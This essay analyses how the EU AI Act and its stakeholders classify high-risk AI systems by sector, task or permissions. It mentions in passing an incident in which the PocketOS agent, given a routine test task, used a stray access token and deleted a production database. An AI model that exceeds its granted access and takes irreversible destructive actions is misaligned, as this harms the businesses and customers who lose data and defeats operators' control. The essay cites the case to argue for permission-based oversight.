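Facial recognition shows how a user can game a task label. The EU AI Act bans most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, but it allows police to search recorded images under stricter conditions. The digital rights group Access Now warned in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) that governments could avoid the ban by giving a nearly real-time system some features of one that searches recorded images. It said Hungary was already defending its system by arguing that it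 was only nearly instant.

Access Now also wants providers to repeat the Act's conformity assessment whenever they put a new or changed language model into a high-risk system. A company that changes models every two months would need six assessments a year. The concern is reasonable, since a new model can make different mistakes. But replacing the model in a recruitment ranker only affects how likely it is to fail. Both labels stay the same because the system still ranks applicants. The labels go out of date when a customer starts using a drafting tool to rank applicants, which may not require any change to the software.

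### Six systems under three rules

Three simplified rules show how much the choice of label matters:

- The sector rule covers every system used in health or employment.
- The task rule covers systems that rank people, and systems that can take hard-to-reverse actions without approval.
- The combined rule covers only systems that meet both conditions.

The table applies them to the hospital and recruitment systems and to two others. One is an agent that edits a car rental company's booking database and can delete records without approval. The other is a general-purpose assistant that writes, analyses documents and uses software tools for anyone who pays.

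| System | Sector rule | Task rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital letter-drafter | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hospital triage ranker | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruitment letter-drafter | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Recruitment ranker | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Database agent | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| General-purpose assistant | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |

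All three rules cover the two ranking tools. Among the letter-drafting tools, the sector rule mostly adds paperwork for those that confirm appointments. Leaving letter-drafting tools out is also risky, because an aftercare letter can state the wrong dose.

Only the task rule covers the rental company's database agent. The sector rule would cover the same agent if a hospital installed it, even though it would delete records in the same way. A lawmaker could defend excluding the rental company's agent because the company chose it and can restrict it or insure against it, while patients and job applicants rarely choose the systems that rank them. But this defense overlooks the customers stranded at the rental desk, who had no choice either.

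Changing "and" to "or" in the combined rule, so that it required either condition instead of both, would extend it to the letter-drafters and the database agent and change three of the six results. The task rule also covers some trivial cases, such as a program that ranks players in an amateur tennis league.

The assistant matters most because a customer can turn it into any of the other five systems and none of the rules can classify it at release.

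The EU's approach is closest to the combined rule and interprets the task broadly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines treat analysing and filtering job applications as one high-risk continuum when the analysis may restrict access to jobs. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its ranker only analyses applications.

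### The case for sector rules

Legal certainty is the argument businesses make most directly. BSA, the trade association for business software companies, welcomed the Act's exhaustive list of uses as "a predictable baseline" in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). It also liked that the Commission can change the list only through a formal legal procedure.

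But a list alone doesn't provide much certainty. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing. Some of that uncertainty was about what high-risk systems must do, and classifying them differently wouldn't have resolved it.

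Sector rules also let governments use the expertise they already have. A medical regulator knows what a late diagnosis can do to a patient, and a financial regulator knows how lenders use credit scores. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made this case in the 2023 *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, which recommends that existing regulators govern AI sector by sector because its risks and benefits depend on context.

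A third argument is that people's rights attach to particular decisions. Under the AI Act, someone harmed by a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These rights make sense for a refused loan or a lost promotion, but not when an agent deletes a database, because there is no decision about a person to explain.

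Such rights don't always need a list of sectors. Access Now points to a February 2025 judgment on data protection law, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people must receive meaningful information about how an automated decision was made, even when trade secrets are involved. That right depends on automation, a property of the task, and applies in any field.

### The case against fixed lists

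SCSP favours sector regulators but opposes giving them a "static list of technologies and applications". Its framework has four steps:

- The regulator checks whether a use has any foreseeable harm or benefit serious enough to justify a full assessment.
- It then assesses ten categories of harm, such as physical injury and loss of liberty, alongside ten categories of benefit.
- It decides whether the use is "highly consequential" and so needs its attention.
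- It reassesses the use periodically as the system or its setting changes.

SCSP assesses the severity of a harm by how acute it is, how many people it reaches, whether it falls disproportionately on some of them and how long it lasts. Duration includes how hard it is to appeal or recover, so it covers much of what reversibility means. SCSP assesses likelihood by the harm's probability, its frequency, how hard it is to detect and whether people can opt out. Difficulty of detection could equally count towards severity, because people can't limit a harm they haven't noticed.

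Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* reports that the researchers found the draft EU AI Act's categories too rigid and wanted something easier to update than legislation. They also thought the Act neglected AI's benefits. A regulator using their framework could decide to encourage a system rather than restrict it.

This flexibility makes the result harder to predict. SCSP suggests several ways to combine the scores but leaves the choice to the regulator. Suppose each of the ten harm categories gets a score from 1 to 5. One system scores 5 for physical injury and 1 for everything else, for a total of 14. Another scores 2 in every category, for a total of 20. A regulator that acts on any score of 5 would select only the first system, while one that acts on totals above 15 would select only the second. SCSP proposes a public registry of past assessments, which would help companies guess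 how a regulator will treat a new product, but until the registry had grown, they would know less than they do with a list.

Lists can also have gaps from the start. Access Now wants the EU to add migration forecasting systems to its list. Such a system may not assess any individual, but if it predicts too few arrivals, a government may prepare too few places for asylum seekers. This shared failure would affect everyone who needed a place, and a simple rule for systems that rank people would not cover it either.

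The other complaint is that a list treats trivial and decisive systems in the same field alike. ACT, an association of small software developers, says in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) that several listed uses are broad enough to cover tools that don't materially influence the decision. ACT would limit each entry to systems that make the decision or materially influence it.

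In July 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked the Commission to take autonomy into account and proposed separate categories for autonomous decision-making systems, assistive systems, pattern-recognition systems and others. Some of these categories describe how software works rather than how autonomous it is. Software that ranks job applicants would probably count as assistive because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the ranking largely determines it.

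### The dispute over minor-task exemptions

The exemption for minor tasks was meant for trivial systems, but the 2025 and 2026 consultations showed little agreement on its limits. Civil-society groups and data protection authorities mainly worry that providers will claim it too easily, because they assess their own systems.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), opposed a proposal to stop registering exempt systems, saying it would create an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also warned that the change would make it harder for organisations to check a system before using it. Lawmakers kept registration but removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the form, so the public now gets no such summary for any exempt system. In 2025, Access Now had objected that police and migration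 authorities could keep this summary secret.

According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, CDT Europe, another digital rights group, argued that systems with a material influence on decisions should never be exempt, even if they seem to meet one of the conditions. It also said that some of the Commission's examples wrongly imply that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft's general principle supports CDT Europe's view, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, so the disagreement is over whether the examples follow that principle.

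Businesses find the exemption too narrow. BSA wants it to cover a system that checks whether job applicants have the required experience, if a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the results. That review can catch wrongful rejections only if it includes rejected applicants. If 400 of 1,000 applicants have the experience and the system wrongly rejects 5% of those 400, a recruiter who looks only at the applicants who passed will miss 20 qualified people.

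BSA also asks for an objective threshold for "material influence" that would exclude standard tools such as summarisers. A clear threshold would help, but summarisers are a poor choice for a blanket exemption because an official can't consider a fact that the summary omits.

ACT and CDT Europe would both classify a system by whether it materially influences decisions, but they disagree about what human review shows about that influence. ACT says that having a reviewer who is genuinely able to change the outcome should count in favour of an exemption, while CDT Europe stresses that such reviewers often follow the AI anyway. Measuring how much a system influences reviewers would provide better evidence than a promise of oversight, although the result might not hold for every customer.

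The two sides also disagree about penalties. BSA wants a transition period in which authorities don't treat good-faith mistakes as evasion, and the German Chamber would reserve sanctions for deliberate misrepresentation. Small companies have a fair case for some leniency, because the rules are new and the central term is vague. But leniency changes the incentive. Suppose a false exemption saves a provider €200,000 and an authority checks one exempt system in twenty. A fine of €4 million would cancel the expected gain. If the authority can prove intent in only a quarter of the false claims it finds, the fine would have to be €16 million. (This ignores damage to the provider's reputation and the cost of complying later.)

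### Why general-purpose agents strain both labels

An office worker might use the same AI assistant to draft a letter, rank job applicants and correct a customer database. The provider knew neither the field nor the task when it released the assistant.

Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups say the Commission's broad reading of intended purpose could classify such products as high-risk. The German Chamber adds that the approach blurs the distinction between a product's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, two terms the Act defines separately.

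BSA would make the customer responsible for any high-risk use it chooses. The customer knows the field and the task, but a customer such as a ten-person recruitment firm can't inspect or retrain the model and would depend on a much larger supplier for information. Moving the label to the customer could therefore leave the duties with the party least able to carry them out.

BSA also wants a provider's contract terms to count in its favour if they forbid high-risk uses. Such terms are easy to write but hard to enforce. ACT makes a stronger case for narrow products built on general-purpose models. A calendar app that accepts only dates and names can't rank applicants, even if the model behind it could, and an authority can confirm this by trying the app.

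Agents are also hard to label by their assigned task, because they choose their own steps. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had started on a routine task in a test environment, so a label based on that task would not have reflected the danger. The German Chamber says that many agents only move information, handle documents or coordinate work, and that they should not be presumed high-risk just because several AI components interact. That is reasonable for an agent that can do nothing else.

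### Classifying agents by their permissions

A regulator could instead classify an agent by what it can read, change or send. This table describes an agent that manages bookings for the car rental company. The field and the assigned task are the same in every row.

| Permissions | Worst direct result |
|---|---|
| Read bookings | Shows its user details that the user shouldn't see |
| Read bookings and send emails | Leaks customers' details to strangers |
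| Read and change bookings, with no access to backups | Disrupts the business until staff restore the data |
| Read, change and delete both bookings and backups | Destroys the records permanently |

An agent's risk depends more on its combination of permissions than on any single one. For example, an agent poses a serious risk of leaking confidential data only if it can both read that data and send it to outsiders, such as by email. Singapore's framework already distinguishes between agents that can change data and those that can only read it, and the insurance scheme for agents weights individual actions in a similar way.

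BSA comes close to proposing a permissions test in its comments on safety components. It argues that a system should not count as a safety component if a human reviews its output and the system "cannot directly act on or control" what it analyses. Its example is software that analyses pressure in a city's water pipes without controlling the supply.

Permissions do fairly well on the four tests. The provider of a general-purpose agent can't know them at release, but the organisation that installs it can list them before switching it on. An authority can check them in the settings and logs without judging anyone's state of mind. When permissions change, the system can record the change and prompt a new assessment.

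Gaming is also less of a problem when the class depends on an agent's permissions. A company that removes an agent's power to delete backups to avoid a stricter class has made the agent safer, which rewriting its advertisements would not do. A company could still split permissions between two agents that pass information to each other, so an assessor would need to assess them together. The assessor would also have to count every password and access token the agent can reach, including stray ones like the token the PocketOS agent found.

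The main weakness of a permissions rule is that people may act on what a read-only system tells them. The hospital's triage ranker only needs to read records and display a list, so the rule would put it in the lowest class with the recruitment ranker. The database agent would be in the highest class. These results are almost the reverse of the combined rule's. BSA's water example has the same problem, because operators who trust the software may respond hours late if it misses a burst pipe.

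Permissions limit the damage an agent can do directly, but they don't measure its influence on people. A regulator could use permissions to decide which agents need approval steps and protected backups, and keep a list of uses to cover systems that advise on decisions about people. A general-purpose assistant would need a new assessment if its user let it delete records or asked it to rank job applicants, even though ranking applicants wouldn't change its permissions.
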